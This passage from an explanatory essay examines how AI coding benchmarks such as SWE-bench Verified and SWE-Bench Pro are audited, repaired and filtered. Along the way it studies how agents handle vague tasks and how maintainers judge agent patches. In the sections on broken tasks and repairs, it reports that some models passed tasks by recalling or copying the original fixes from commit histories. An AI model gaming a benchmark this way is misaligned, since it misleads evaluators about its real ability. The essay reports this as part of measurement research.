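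Reviewers also disagree about the kind of fault. In 74% of cases, OpenAI's engineers agreed with the fault categories its agents had assigned. Aggarwal and Hu cite a test of automatic auditors against faults that benchmark maintainers had acknowledged. In that test, counting any flag on a faulty task as a detection overstated the detection rate by up to 54 points. An auditor can flag a faulty task for the wrong reason, which matters little if the task will be dropped but a great deal if it will be repaired.

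Whether an error is blamed on the tests or the specification can depend on how reviewers frame the question. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) used two protocols to classify 57 coding errors that an automatic auditor had missed in all 20 of its readings. The first protocol began with whether the visible tests exercised the input that failed, and 46 of the 57 errors were attributed to gaps in those tests. The second began with whether the specification determined the right answer. Using it, two raters agreed that the specification left the answer open in 44 cases, and they found only two where the visible tests were the sole problem. The definitions and raters also changed between protocols, so the study doesn't show which change mattered.

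### Before and after repair in other benchmarks

Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that an agent completes by typing commands into a computer, allows a more direct test. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports how often agents solved individual tasks before and after the benchmark's makers repaired them. Before the repairs, agents solved seven of these tasks in fewer than 10% of attempts.

| Task | Solve rate before repair | Solve rate after repair |
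|---|---|---|
| Write a program that runs as both C and Python | 5.0% | 80.0% |
| Train an image classifier with Caffe, an older software library | 5.0% | 69.2% |
| Write a program that runs as both Rust and C | 5.0% | 66.7% |
| Install Windows 3.11 | 0.0% | 23.3% |
| Extract a game's moves from a video | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| Filter JavaScript out of a web page | 0.0% | 6.7% |
| Build the game Doom for a MIPS processor | 6.7% | 1.7% |

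The top three tasks were broken, and the bottom three look hard, since agents still mostly failed them after the repair. Installing Windows was probably both broken and hard. Before the repair, the solve rates would not have distinguished these tasks, and a filter that dropped every task agents rarely solved would have discarded all seven. Small changes in solve rate may be due to chance, and a task that looks hard may still have a fault the makers missed, but agents solved every task at least once after the repair.

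*SWE-Bench Pro V2* suggests that faults played a larger role. After its repairs, agents solved up to 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks, whereas OpenAI had reported a best score of 80.3% on the original 731. These scores are only roughly comparable, because the agents are probably newer and the 89 removed tasks may have included some of the hardest. On a group of 51 hard tasks, the agents' solve rates still ranged from 52.9% to 98.0%.

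Corrections produced smaller gains in benchmarks of data work. In *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), which tests whether agents can build data pipelines, they raised one agent's successes from 46 to 66 of 203 data tables (22.7% to 32.5%). Part of the gain came from removing answer columns that no agent could have matched. The agent still failed on about two thirds of the tables, so most of this benchmark's difficulty remained after the corrections.

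Corrections to ScienceAgentBench, a set of data analysis tasks from scientific research, barely changed the scores. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that the solve rate rose from 6.5% to 8.2% for the small model Qwen3-8B and from 14.7% to 15.0% for the larger Qwen3-32B. One specially trained model's score on a related measure fell from 43.1% to 41.2% because the old grader had scored it too high.

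Office tasks have faults like those in coding tasks. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) describes a task that asked the agent to push a meeting back by two hours but did not allow meetings to end after 6 pm. In the answer key, the meeting ended at 6.30 pm, so an agent that correctly refused was marked as failing. In another task, the agent had to find the person with the fewest assignments, but its search tool returned only five results.

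A faulty grader can also hide difficulty. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) studied 4,320 recorded runs on 30 tasks whose grader checks the final state of a database. Replaying each agent's actions on a clean copy of the database and comparing the results with the correct state lowered the overall solve rate from 94.3% to 65.5%. The typical task lost 19 points and nine tasks lost more than 40, so some tasks that had looked easy were much harder than others. A filter based on the original solve rates would have kept them as sound, easy tasks.

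### Broken tasks that models solve anyway

A model can also pass a broken task, so such tasks are not necessarily impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 Verified tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The engineers may have overestimated the obstacles, or the model may have guessed the same names and wording as the maintainers, but OpenAI suspected that the model remembered the published fixes.

To test whether models remembered the Verified tasks, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task over 15 turns, trying different prompts to make them reveal details. Because GPT-5 had each task's description, fix and tests, a separate model checked the strongest cases for answers that GPT-5 had leaked. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, recalled a task's new rule for valid usernames and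 the line numbers of the change when given only the task's identifier. OpenAI says that models were more likely to succeed on tasks they had seen in training, but it doesn't give the size of the effect.

Similar doubts apply to SWE-Bench Pro. A model that scores 80.3% fails about 144 of the 731 tasks. Even if all those failures were among the 200 tasks that the agents' review found broken, the model must have passed the other 56. Weak tests could explain about 30 of these passes, which leaves at least 26 tasks where the model somehow met a demand that reviewers considered unfair or misleading. OpenAI's February audit found less evidence of memorisation in SWE-Bench Pro than in Verified, but The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped the benchmark after finding that some models had copied fixes from the projects' commit histories.

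A model that remembers a task's fix can make a broken task look fair or a hard one look easy. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, treats a requirement as inferable if most models meet it without being told. If the models have all seen the fix, this rule will count recall as inference. Memory is a less likely explanation for Aggarwal and Hu's 61%, since a model that had reproduced the maintainers' fix would have passed the original tests.

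*ALIAS* (2026) separates memory from skill by changing the names used in its tasks. The tasks ask for specifications in TLA+, a language for describing how computer systems should behave, and 78 of the 111 task descriptions omit a name that the grader requires. On the renamed tasks, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell by 10.4 points when the grader required the right names and by 3.1 points when it checked only behaviour. GPT-5's score fell by 2.4 points with the first grader and did not fall with the second. Much of Opus 4.8's advantage on the original tasks therefore came from producing the expected names, which a grader that checked only behaviour would not have rewarded.

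## What clear, testable tasks leave out of real work

Repairing a faulty task makes its grading fairer, but it can't restore kinds of work that the benchmark hardly contains. Brand and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, cite an Amazon analysis that classifies 87% of SWE-bench Verified tasks as bug fixes, 9% as feature requests and 4% as refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). In 78% of the tasks, the maintainers changed only functions, not classes, which group functions and data into larger units. Reviewers thought an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of the tasks in under an hour.

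Brand and Denain blame part of this mix on the human screen, which dropped tickets with unclear scope that an engineer might have solved with more context. They accept that the screen was necessary but write that the biased subset it left is "not the messy reality most engineers face".

Real work includes clear tickets too. Some critics object that issue texts in SWE-bench Verified sometimes suggest a fix, but Brand and Denain disagree because many projects ask for a suggested fix in their issue templates. Filtering for clarity leaves out the unclear tickets, and there are many of them. OpenAI's reviewers flagged the issue text in more than a third of the original sample.

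### Abilities that go with the vague tasks

A contributor who picks up the scikit-learn ticket about the useless "copy" argument first has to find out what the user wants and whether the maintainers agree. The code's history may answer this, and if it doesn't, the contributor asks. The contributor then has to choose between repairing the argument and retiring it. Both are reasonable, and the better choice depends on how many existing programs pass it. Finally, the contributor has to write code and documentation that other people can maintain.

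A benchmark that excludes unclear or hard-to-test tickets tests little of an agent's ability to work out what is wanted or choose between designs. Its agents get a settled request, can't ask anyone about it, and usually have one sensible design to find. Unit tests can check that a repaired function returns the right value, but not whether the code is readable, whether it follows the project's conventions, or whether the change was worth making.

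A single pass-or-fail score also doesn't show which ability an agent lacked. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) therefore scores an agent's clarification of the request, its plan and its code separately. It grades each plan against a prepared list of steps, which may penalize a sound plan that differs from the list.

### Scale AI's objection and the reply to it

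On its web page for the benchmark, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, Scale AI objects that makers of earlier benchmarks often remove ambiguous issues, "which doesn't reflect a real developer's workflow". Scale AI instead had experts rewrite the issues. They gave each task a problem statement and a list of requirements, sometimes with notes on interfaces, meant to give enough context to reproduce the original change without dictating how to write it.

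Rewriting the tasks kept larger changes in SWE-Bench Pro but removed the vagueness. The maintainers' fixes average 107 lines in 4.1 files, and when Scale AI released the benchmark in 2025, the best models solved about 23% of its public tasks, compared with more than 70% of SWE-bench Verified. But an agent gets a fuller specification than most developers do, so it has no more need to find out what someone wants than it does on Verified. Scale AI's argument supports rewriting tasks to preserve their technical difficulty, but it doesn't show that the benchmark tests how agents handle unclear requests.

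Keeping the original vague text would not test whether an agent notices ambiguity and asks about it, because, as OpenAI points out, the hidden tests check for one specific change. Suppose a ticket has four defensible readings, the tests accept one of them, and nobody answers questions. An agent that codes perfectly but picks a reading at random passes 25% of the time. So does an equally skilled agent that notices the ambiguity and would have asked, because it also has to pick. With three independent tries, each has a 58% chance of passing at least once. That score depends on luck in picking the accepted reading, and an agent that remembers the project's own fix will beat both.

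Removing vague tasks from a benchmark means it no longer tests whether agents can handle vagueness, but keeping them with one fixed set of tests adds noise without measuring that ability. Measuring it requires giving agents some way to get the missing information.

### Agents that can ask

Several groups have built that into benchmarks. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to shorten all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified into vague summaries. Agents then worked with the full issue, with only the summary, or with the summary and a simulated user. The simulated user was a second copy of GPT-4o that had the full issue and answered only from it.

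Asking questions helped every model, raising the solve rate by up to 74% over the summary alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-information solve rate, Claude Sonnet 3.5 about 80%, and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. These gains depended on a prompt that required the models to ask questions, which they mostly didn't do otherwise. Most models also struggled to tell vague issues from clear ones. Only the two Sonnet models did so with notable accuracy, at 89% and 84%.

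The researchers found that real issues that people had marked as underspecified contained more code snippets, error messages and steps to reproduce the fault than the summaries did. Real vague tickets therefore give an agent more to work with, so the experiment probably overstates how much vagueness lowers scores. However, Qwen 3 Coder sometimes filled gaps in the summaries from its own knowledge, which may have raised its score on them and made the effect of vagueness look smaller.

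Two benchmarks by Scale AI researchers deliberately remove information from SWE-Bench Pro tasks. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) had annotators put three to five information gaps into each of 300 tasks, half from SWE-Bench Pro and half from BIRD, a set of database questions. One question asks for a count of "quick pit stops" in motor races without defining "quick". The agent discovers most gaps only after it starts work, and it can ask a tool, which returns a missing fact if the agent's question targets that fact.

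| Model | Software tasks, all information given | Software tasks, agent must ask | Share of gaps it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |

The fall is large, but the scoring exaggerates it, because an agent must close every gap in a task to pass and tasks have 3.8 gaps on average. An agent that asked about 80% of the gaps, and missed them independently, would close every gap in only about 43% of tasks. At Claude Opus 4.6's rate of 35%, the figure is under 2% per attempt. The share of gaps an agent asks about is a better measure of the ability, but it is also low. On the software tasks, every model asked about less than 40% of the gaps.

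*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) deleted one or two pieces of information at a time from tasks and ran agents on the result to see whether the deletion mattered. Of the 100 altered SWE-Bench Pro tasks, agents failed 31 every time, had mixed results on 34, and reliably worked out the missing part in 35. Those 35 harmless deletions support the earlier point that a reviewer who reads only the ticket will reject too many tasks. The researchers chose this mix for the benchmark, though, so it doesn't estimate how often real omissions are harmless.

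| Model | Full text | Shortened text, no questions | Shortened text, questions allowed | Runs in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.0% | 79.0% | 79.0% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.3% | 69.0% | 73.0% | 12% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.0% | 69.0% | 91.0% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.7% | 73.0% | 72.0% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 ranks third of the four models on the clear tasks, but first by 12 points when agents can ask questions. The first column covers the 75 original tasks and the others cover 100 variants of them, so this does not mean GPT-5.2 did better with less information. But a benchmark of clear tasks could not have predicted the change in ranking.

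Asking questions also takes up the user's time. In another part of the study, on tasks that use a variety of software tools, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was present and waiting to help or that the user was a busy executive. It asked 266 questions in the first case and 124 in the second, and its gain in partial credit from asking fell from 25.6 points to 16.7. Real work includes judging when a question is worth somebody's time, so *HiL-Bench* counts irrelevant questions against an agent.

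Both benchmarks also have a selection bias. Pu and colleagues began with the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, kept the 417 with at least three tests that the fix had to turn from failing to passing, and then kept the 100 that all three of their reference models had solved at least once in three tries. Trinh and colleagues likewise chose tasks that top models solve about 85% of the time with full information. This selection is reasonable because a failure on such a task suggests that the missing information caused it, not the difficulty of the code. But it means the benchmarks only show how agents handle vagueness in work they could already do. They leave out tasks that are both hard and vague, the kind that OpenAI's screen removed most often.

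Some evidence suggests that artificial gaps are easier to handle than real ones. *IdeaAMBIG* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected 163 gaps that people had run into when they tried to implement published research methods, and made another 497 by altering one detail in a complete description. When shown the gap, the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, proposed a useful way to close it for 80.6% of the real gaps and 96.2% of the artificial ones. It was much worse at finding gaps, locating 9.6% of the real ones and 12.2% of the artificial ones. The benchmark credits only the annotated gap in each description, and it covers research methods, so the figures may not carry over to software tickets. The low detection rate agrees with *HiL-Bench*, where agents often didn't notice that they were missing something.

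Most of this evidence concerns small tasks. *ICAE-Bench* (2026) notes that earlier studies of clarification mostly used single functions or repairs to existing code, where a missing detail usually affects one patch. In a project built from scratch, an unstated requirement can change the architecture.

### What happens when nobody answers

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) varies the kind of information that is missing and keeps the rest of the task fixed. It adapts 48 practical jobs, such as setting directory permissions or transcribing audio, from two existing benchmarks. Each job has six less clear versions, 288 in all, in which the goal, the context or the constraints (rules about what the agent may touch) are either ambiguous or absent. A task with a missing goal might name a file but not say what to do with it. A task with missing context might not say which of several data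 sources is authoritative.

The researchers ran five models in each of four harnesses (the programs that manage a model's context and tool use), three times per task, for a total of 20,160 runs. An agent succeeded if it finished the job and obeyed the constraints in the full version of the task.

| What was unclear | Finished the job | Obeyed the constraints | Succeeded | Estimated success if questions got answers |
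|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Agents got no reply to their questions in these runs, so a run in which the agent stopped to ask usually counted as unfinished, even though asking may have been the right thing to do. The last column corrects for this by giving each run that asked a question the same system's average result on the full instructions, which assumes that the answer would have restored all the missing information. Even then, no version comes near 76.5%, mostly because agents seldom asked. They asked in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs with unclear instructions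 in three of the harnesses, and in 26.6% in the fourth, NullClaw.

The bottom row shows the guessing problem again. With the constraints missing, agents finished as many jobs as they did with full instructions but never succeeded, because the grader enforced a rule they hadn't been given. Their score of zero is therefore weak evidence about their skill. It may partly reflect a lack of caution, since a careful worker might have avoided obviously private data without a rule, but the score can't separate caution from knowledge of the unstated rule. The rows for ambiguous goals and context have a milder version of the same problem, because the grader accepts only the original task even where other readings were reasonable.

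The results by model matter most for selection bias. GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates of the five models with the full instructions, but their average success rates across the six unclear versions ranked fourth and fifth.

| Model | Average success on unclear versions | Succeeded in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 24.8% | 11.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 23.7% | 12.3% |
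| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 19.5% | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.0% | 10.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.6% | 7.1% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked last of the five models on full instructions and first when the goal was missing. This design would underrate a model that stops to ask questions, but Huang and colleagues found that the order by average success stayed the same after they corrected for this. The grader's narrow definition of success could still favour some models, but *AM-Bench* and *LHAW* both suggest that a model's rank on clear tasks is a weak guide to its rank on unclear ones.

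### Reliability, and too much of it

Exam theory gives the best argument for filtering, and also its limit. Write an agent's score X as T + E. T is the score that the agent would average over many equally suitable sets of tests, and E is the error from the particular tests that the benchmark happens to use, including any arbitrary demands they make. Reliability, r, is the share of the variation in X between agents that comes from T. Let Y be what the score should predict, such as the share of a team's tickets that each agent could close. If E is random, it has no correlation with Y, and then:

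corr(X, Y) = corr(T, Y) × √r

A score can't correlate with anything more strongly than the square root of its reliability, so a reliability of 0.49 limits the correlation to 0.70, however realistic the tasks are. Grading a vague task with a fixed set of tests lowers reliability because much of the result depends on which interpretation of the task the tests happen to accept.

Filtering raises √r, but it lowers corr(T, Y) if it also removes part of the job. Suppose a filter raises reliability from 0.49 to 0.81, so that √r rises from 0.7 to 0.9, but the remaining tasks are so much narrower than the job that corr(T, Y) falls from 0.9 to 0.7. The score's correlation with the job, which is the product of the two, stays at 0.63. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published the real ones for SWE-bench, but the example shows that a gain in reliability alone is not enough to tell whether a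 filter was worthwhile.

Pushing for consistency can itself do harm. In 1954 the American psychologist Jane Loevinger described the attenuation paradox, in which, past a certain point, making a test's items more alike raises its reliability but lowers its validity. In an invented example, five agents have skill levels from 1 to 5, and an agent solves a task whenever its skill is at least the task's difficulty. One benchmark has four tasks of difficulty 3, and another has four tasks of difficulty 2, 3, 4 and 5.

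| | Four tasks of equal difficulty | Four tasks of rising difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, weakest agent to strongest | 0, 0, 4, 4, 4 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Internal consistency | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Correlation of score with skill | 0.87 | 1.00 |

Internal consistency measures how well the tasks agree with one another about which agents are good, and exam makers often use it to estimate reliability from one sitting. The uniform benchmark is perfect by that measure because its four tasks are really one task asked four times. It separates strong agents from weak ones and can't tell the three best apart. (Both benchmarks would give the same scores on every rerun, so the second doesn't break the square-root rule. Its 0.80 underestimates its reliability because its tasks differ in difficulty.)

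A filter that keeps mostly short, clear bug fixes moves a benchmark toward the left-hand column. Neighbouring top submissions to Verified differ by one task, as the paradox would predict for strong agents on easy items, although limited progress between similar models would produce the same gap.

### Maintainers as graders

METR's study of maintainers compares the two kinds of grading directly. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 contributions that five AI models, released between mid-2024 and late 2025, had written for tasks from Verified. The maintainers worked on GitHub as they normally would and weren't told which contributions came from a person. They either accepted each one or asked for changes.

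METR reports that maintainers would reject roughly half of the contributions that passed the tests. The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection. Some of the code broke other parts of the project or did not fix the problem despite passing the tests. Other code worked but was verbose or ignored the project's standards, and unit tests do not check for either.

Maintainers' judgments are noisy. To measure the noise, METR mixed in 47 of the original human fixes, which the same projects had merged years earlier, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR then divided every acceptance rate by 68%, so an agent with a 34% rate would get 50%. After this adjustment, the acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test score. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Together the two gaps imply that about 58% of the agents' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers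 accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

The adjustment assumes that maintainers are equally likely to reject a good patch whether it comes from an agent or a person. It also rests on only 47 fixes, so the 68% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, which METR's published error for the gap leaves out. The adjusted gap would shrink to about 16 points at 55% and grow to about 30 at 81%, so it persists across that range.

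Some of the rejections of human fixes may not be noise. The issues were old, standards may have changed since, and the maintainers worked without the automatic checks that normally run on a contribution. They rated the human fixes as 90% of the way to acceptance on average, and about 85% of them as at least 80% of the way, so much of the disagreement was about small remaining changes. When METR counted every contribution at least 80% of the way to acceptance as a success, the unadjusted gap fell from 34.9 points to 23.8.

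The automatic tests accept all of the original fixes, but SWE-bench's task selection guarantees this. On this evidence, the tests grade more consistently than the maintainers but less realistically. Random disagreement between maintainers matters less as the number of tasks grows, and over METR's 95 tasks, chance adds a standard error of at most about five points to one agent's score. More tasks would not shrink the rest of the gap between the tests' and maintainers' judgments, because the tests would still pass code that maintainers don't want.

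The study's design favoured the agents in some ways and disadvantaged them in others. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor revises a patch after review. METR says it has not found a limit on what the models can do. It told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. It also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests, which may have penalised the agents. METR checked 27 tasks with such failures and found one where a maintainer would have accepted the patch, but it had not picked the tasks at random. The gap varied by project, from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest.

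METR also converted the scores into time horizons, the length of task that a model completes half of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when judged by maintainers. Joel Becker, one of the researchers, played down such gaps in a remark quoted in The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, arguing that AI capabilities double every three to six months, so even a tenfold gap closes fast. At that pace, the horizon based on maintainers' verdicts would reach 50 minutes in roughly 8 to 16 months, if acceptance by maintainers improves as quickly as test scores do. METR estimates that acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly, but the evidence for a difference is weak and mostly disappears when the comparison includes only models that were the best of their time.

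## Ways to clean a task set without losing its hard tasks

*Benchmarks as Software* describes filtering as trading coverage for precision, and on SWE-bench the long tasks lost the most coverage. A benchmark maker who finds a faulty task can repair it instead of dropping it. The maker can also favour hard tasks when choosing among those that pass, weight the score to undo the shift in difficulty, or write new tasks. All of these methods keep something that filtering would lose, but they can bias the score in other ways.

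### Repairing tasks instead of removing them

Zheng, Shang and colleagues (2026) repaired part of SWE-Bench Pro and released the result as *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*. According to Aggarwal and Hu, who used some of these repairs to check their own method, the project collected 119 tasks with publicly reported problems and revised 102 of them. In 75 of those, the tests required a specific string, type, order or boundary behaviour that the specification did not state.

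Relying on reports misses many faults. The 119 tasks are 16% of the public set, but OpenAI's two reviews judged 27% and 34% of it broken. Aggarwal and Hu's models flagged 201 of the 656 public tasks outside the 75 (31%). Reports probably come mainly from people whose agents failed, so a task with weak tests is less likely to be reported.

The project also stopped agents from reaching code-hosting sites, where they could find the original fixes. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports that, with those sites blocked, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 failures became passes. The net loss is 171 tasks, or about 23 points if the run covered the whole public set. The 102 repairs could add at most 14 points, even if a model had failed all of those tasks before and passed them all afterwards. A single before-and-after score for the project would therefore mostly measure earlier copying and would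 show little about the effect of the repairs.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2*, by researchers at Scale AI and Reflection AI, reviewed every public task. It counts each changed or discarded task under one main fault.

| Main fault | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty grader or set-up | 228 | 19 |
| Tests require something the instruction never states | 119 | 22 |
| Instruction gives away part of the solution or tests | 18 | 4 |
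| Instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 391 | 89 |

The engineers required each instruction to state any behaviour that the original fix adds and a hidden test checks, without saying how the fix achieves it. They never edited a test to match an instruction, and they discarded tasks whose tests were at fault.

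This policy saved most of the tasks with unstated requirements, but it removed 33 of the 34 tasks with inadequate tests. In one of these, the tests for a new caching feature covered only the error cases, so a cache that never stored or returned anything would pass. Better tests could have saved such tasks, but the engineers did not write new ones.

The repairs kept 642 of the 731 tasks (88%), while dropping every task that needed individual work would have left 251. Counts by fault can't show whether the 89 discarded tasks were longer than the rest, so some bias toward short tasks may remain.

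Repairing flawed tasks matters most where tasks are scarce. Dobrovolskii, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Longtail-SWE*, built 202 tasks in 13 programming languages that other benchmarks hardly cover, such as Haskell and Kotlin. They cite SWE-bench Multilingual for the observation that requiring clear descriptions and unambiguous tests favours small code changes. When they could not process every candidate in a language, they started with those that had the largest fixes.

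The method uses three roles. A solver model attempts the task. A judge model reads the attempt alongside the original fix and the tests, and decides whether the solver or the task caused any failure. If the task did, a repair model edits the tests or adds a clarification to the description, and the cycle starts again. A task passes only when three different judge models have accepted it. This took 4.2 rounds of repair on average and up to 14.

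The repairs still missed faults. The team tested eight model set-ups on the resulting 237 tasks, reviewed the attempts, repaired more tasks and excluded 35 that it could not fix without changing their purpose. Some of the models that helped with the repairs, including Kimi K3 and GPT 5.6 Sol, also appear in the benchmark's results. The repair model was responding to these models' misreadings and alternative solutions, so the finished tasks may suit them slightly better than they suit models that took no part. The later review of all eight set-ups' attempts should have reduced this advantage.

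### What a repair can give away

Adding missing details to a specification can reveal the solution, but a long specification may not be evidence that this has happened. Cuadron and Gupta report 189 words per task in SWE-bench Verified and 462 in SWE-Bench Pro, where experts rewrote the issues. Most of the extra length seems to come from the added requirements and interface notes. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which asks models to fix the same issues and prove their fixes correct, measured the problem statements without those additions and found a median of 1,185 characters in Verified and 1,226 in SWE-Bench Pro's Python tasks.

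In Cuadron and Gupta's comparison, fixes average 14 lines in Verified and 170 in SWE-Bench Pro. SWE-Bench Pro's specifications are about 2.4 times as long for changes 12 times as large, so they have under three words per changed line, compared with about 13 in Verified. Length alone therefore doesn't show that a specification is too generous. Ordinary issues are shorter than the specifications in either benchmark, with a median of 91 words across the 21,336 automatically collected tasks in *SWE-rebench* (2025).

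A clarified task can stay hard if its text describes the required result rather than how to reach it. One SWE-Bench Pro task, from an encrypted email program, originally named the error-handling block to update and the function call it surrounded. The repaired version specifies only that an error from the encryption library must surface as the program's own type of error, and which error the login code should then turn it into. The agent now has to find where in the code to make the change.

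Reviewers can find it hard to agree on whether an instruction gives away the solution. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, engineers checked 200 tasks that automatic audits had flagged and judged the complaint wrong for 45. Of those 45 complaints, 26 were that the instruction gave away the solution.

Most of the 119 repairs for unstated requirements added an exact value, message, order or function signature that the tests already enforced. This removes unfair guessing, but it may also alert an agent to a case it would have overlooked. Before accepting a rewritten instruction, the team checked that it contained enough information by having a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its fix, write a solution from the new text. That solution had to pass the hidden tests. This check can't detect an instruction that contains too much information.

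For some kinds of tasks, it is possible to check whether the specification gives away too much. In *FDE-Bench*, Ding, Zhan and colleagues (2026) test whether agents can configure software so that it runs reliably on servers. For every task, they run a simple program that copies the specification into configuration files without looking at the application. If that program succeeds, they reject the task because its specification contained the answer.

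In *Longtail-SWE*, a model can replace implementation hints in the original issue with a marker showing that something is hidden, and later repairs can only add clarifications. Removing hints makes the task harder but less like the original, since real issues often suggest a fix.

Loosening a test has the opposite risk. It can let wrong work pass, as it did in Aggarwal and Hu's control tasks. Their procedure did not check that a loosened test still rejected a plausible but wrong fix. A maker could add that check by generating such fixes, as SWE-ABS does to strengthen tests.

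Two sensible repairs of the same fault can also produce different tasks. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* describes a ScienceAgentBench task that asked for molecules in SMILES, a notation that writes chemical structures as text, while its grader expected something else. The maker could change the grader to accept SMILES or change the instruction to ask for drug names. Since either choice alters what the task measures, the paper recommends that a person approve each repair. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* says makers should also report where any new requirements came from and when they were added. It treats solving an original issue and solving a rewritten specification as separate test conditions.

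### Choosing harder tasks after the screen

Benchmark makers who have more good tasks than they need can choose the harder ones. OpenAI did this with the few long tasks that passed its screen. *TerminalWorld* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turned recordings that developers had shared of their own command-line sessions into 1,530 tasks with automatic tests. The researchers then picked 200 for a verified subset, favouring longer and more specialised tasks within each category of work, and four of them checked these by hand.

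The reference solutions in the subset average 14.8 commands, about 23% more than the 12.0 in the full set, and use about 18% more distinct commands. The category mix stayed similar, although scripting and automation fell from 22.9% of tasks to 17.5%. On average, models solved 39% of the scripting tasks and 88% of the software environment setup tasks. The subset therefore has longer tasks within most categories, but a smaller share of one of the categories that models find hardest. Solution length alone is not enough to tell how much harder the subset is overall.

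The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, solved 62.5% of the subset. This isn't an estimate of its solve rate on all 1,530 tasks, because longer tasks were more likely to be selected. The figure is even less representative of everyday command-line work, because the recordings are mostly planned demonstrations, and the researchers dropped very short sessions and any that used full-screen programs such as text editors.

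The pool had also lost tasks in a way that may have favoured simple ones. An AI agent rebuilt the software environment behind each recording, and it succeeded for 5,035 of 9,492. In more than 90% of the failures, the agent ran out of turns or money, or the software running it crashed. Complicated environments are more likely to use up a budget, so choosing longer tasks afterwards may have partly restored the original difficulty. It could also have made the set harder than the original, but this can't be checked without a measure of difficulty for the discarded recordings.

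A deliberately hard subset is still useful for comparing strong agents. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* has a group of 51 hard tasks, of which Claude Sonnet 5 solved 88.2% and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 58.8%, a difference of 15 tasks. The average over the full set of 642 tasks, where Gemini was slightly ahead with 94.9% against 93.2%, hides this difference.

Choosing hard tasks by running a model on them reintroduces the bias of solve-rate filters. In *Longtail-SWE*, Qwen 3.8 27B attempted every accepted task three times, and the team dropped the tasks it solved every time, except some needed to keep at least 15 per language at that stage. Qwen 3.8 27B is also one of the nine set-ups in the results, where it scored 42.7%. That score is probably too low relative to the others, because the filter removed tasks that Qwen solved reliably but kept tasks that only other set-ups solve reliably. Dobrovolskii and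 colleagues also published a companion set of easier tasks, and running both sets covers a broader range of difficulty.

### Weighting a score back to the original mix

Pollsters whose sample contains too few young people often give each young respondent more weight. Benchmark users can do the same with difficulty groups. If W is a group's share of the work that the score should represent, and p is the agent's solve rate on the group's kept tasks, then:

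weighted score = W₁p₁ + W₂p₂ + … (one term for each group)

Ganhotra's counts for OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 on SWE-bench Verified make a good example. The agent solved 57.6% of the tasks whose original fix changed one file and 25.4% of those whose fix changed several. Its ordinary score is 53.0%, because 85.8% of Verified's tasks belong to the first group. In the full test set, 75.1% of tasks have fixes in one file and 24.9% in several, so:

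(0.751 × 57.6) + (0.249 × 25.4) = 49.6%

The training set is split 49.7% to 50.3%, and with those weights the score falls to 41.4%. The table shows the same calculation for three other systems from Ganhotra's list.

| System | Ordinary score | Full test set's mix | Training set's mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | 55.0% | 50.8% | 40.8% |
| devlo | 54.2% | 49.9% | 39.7% |
| OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 | 53.0% | 49.6% | 41.4% |
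| Composio SWE-Kit | 48.6% | 43.6% | 31.7% |

With the training set's mix, OpenHands moves from third place to first and Composio falls further behind. But OpenHands leads Amazon Q only because it solved three more multi-file tasks, 18 of the 71 compared with 15. Amazon Q solved 13 more single-file tasks, but at this weighting one multi-file task counts for about 0.7 points, as much as six single-file tasks.

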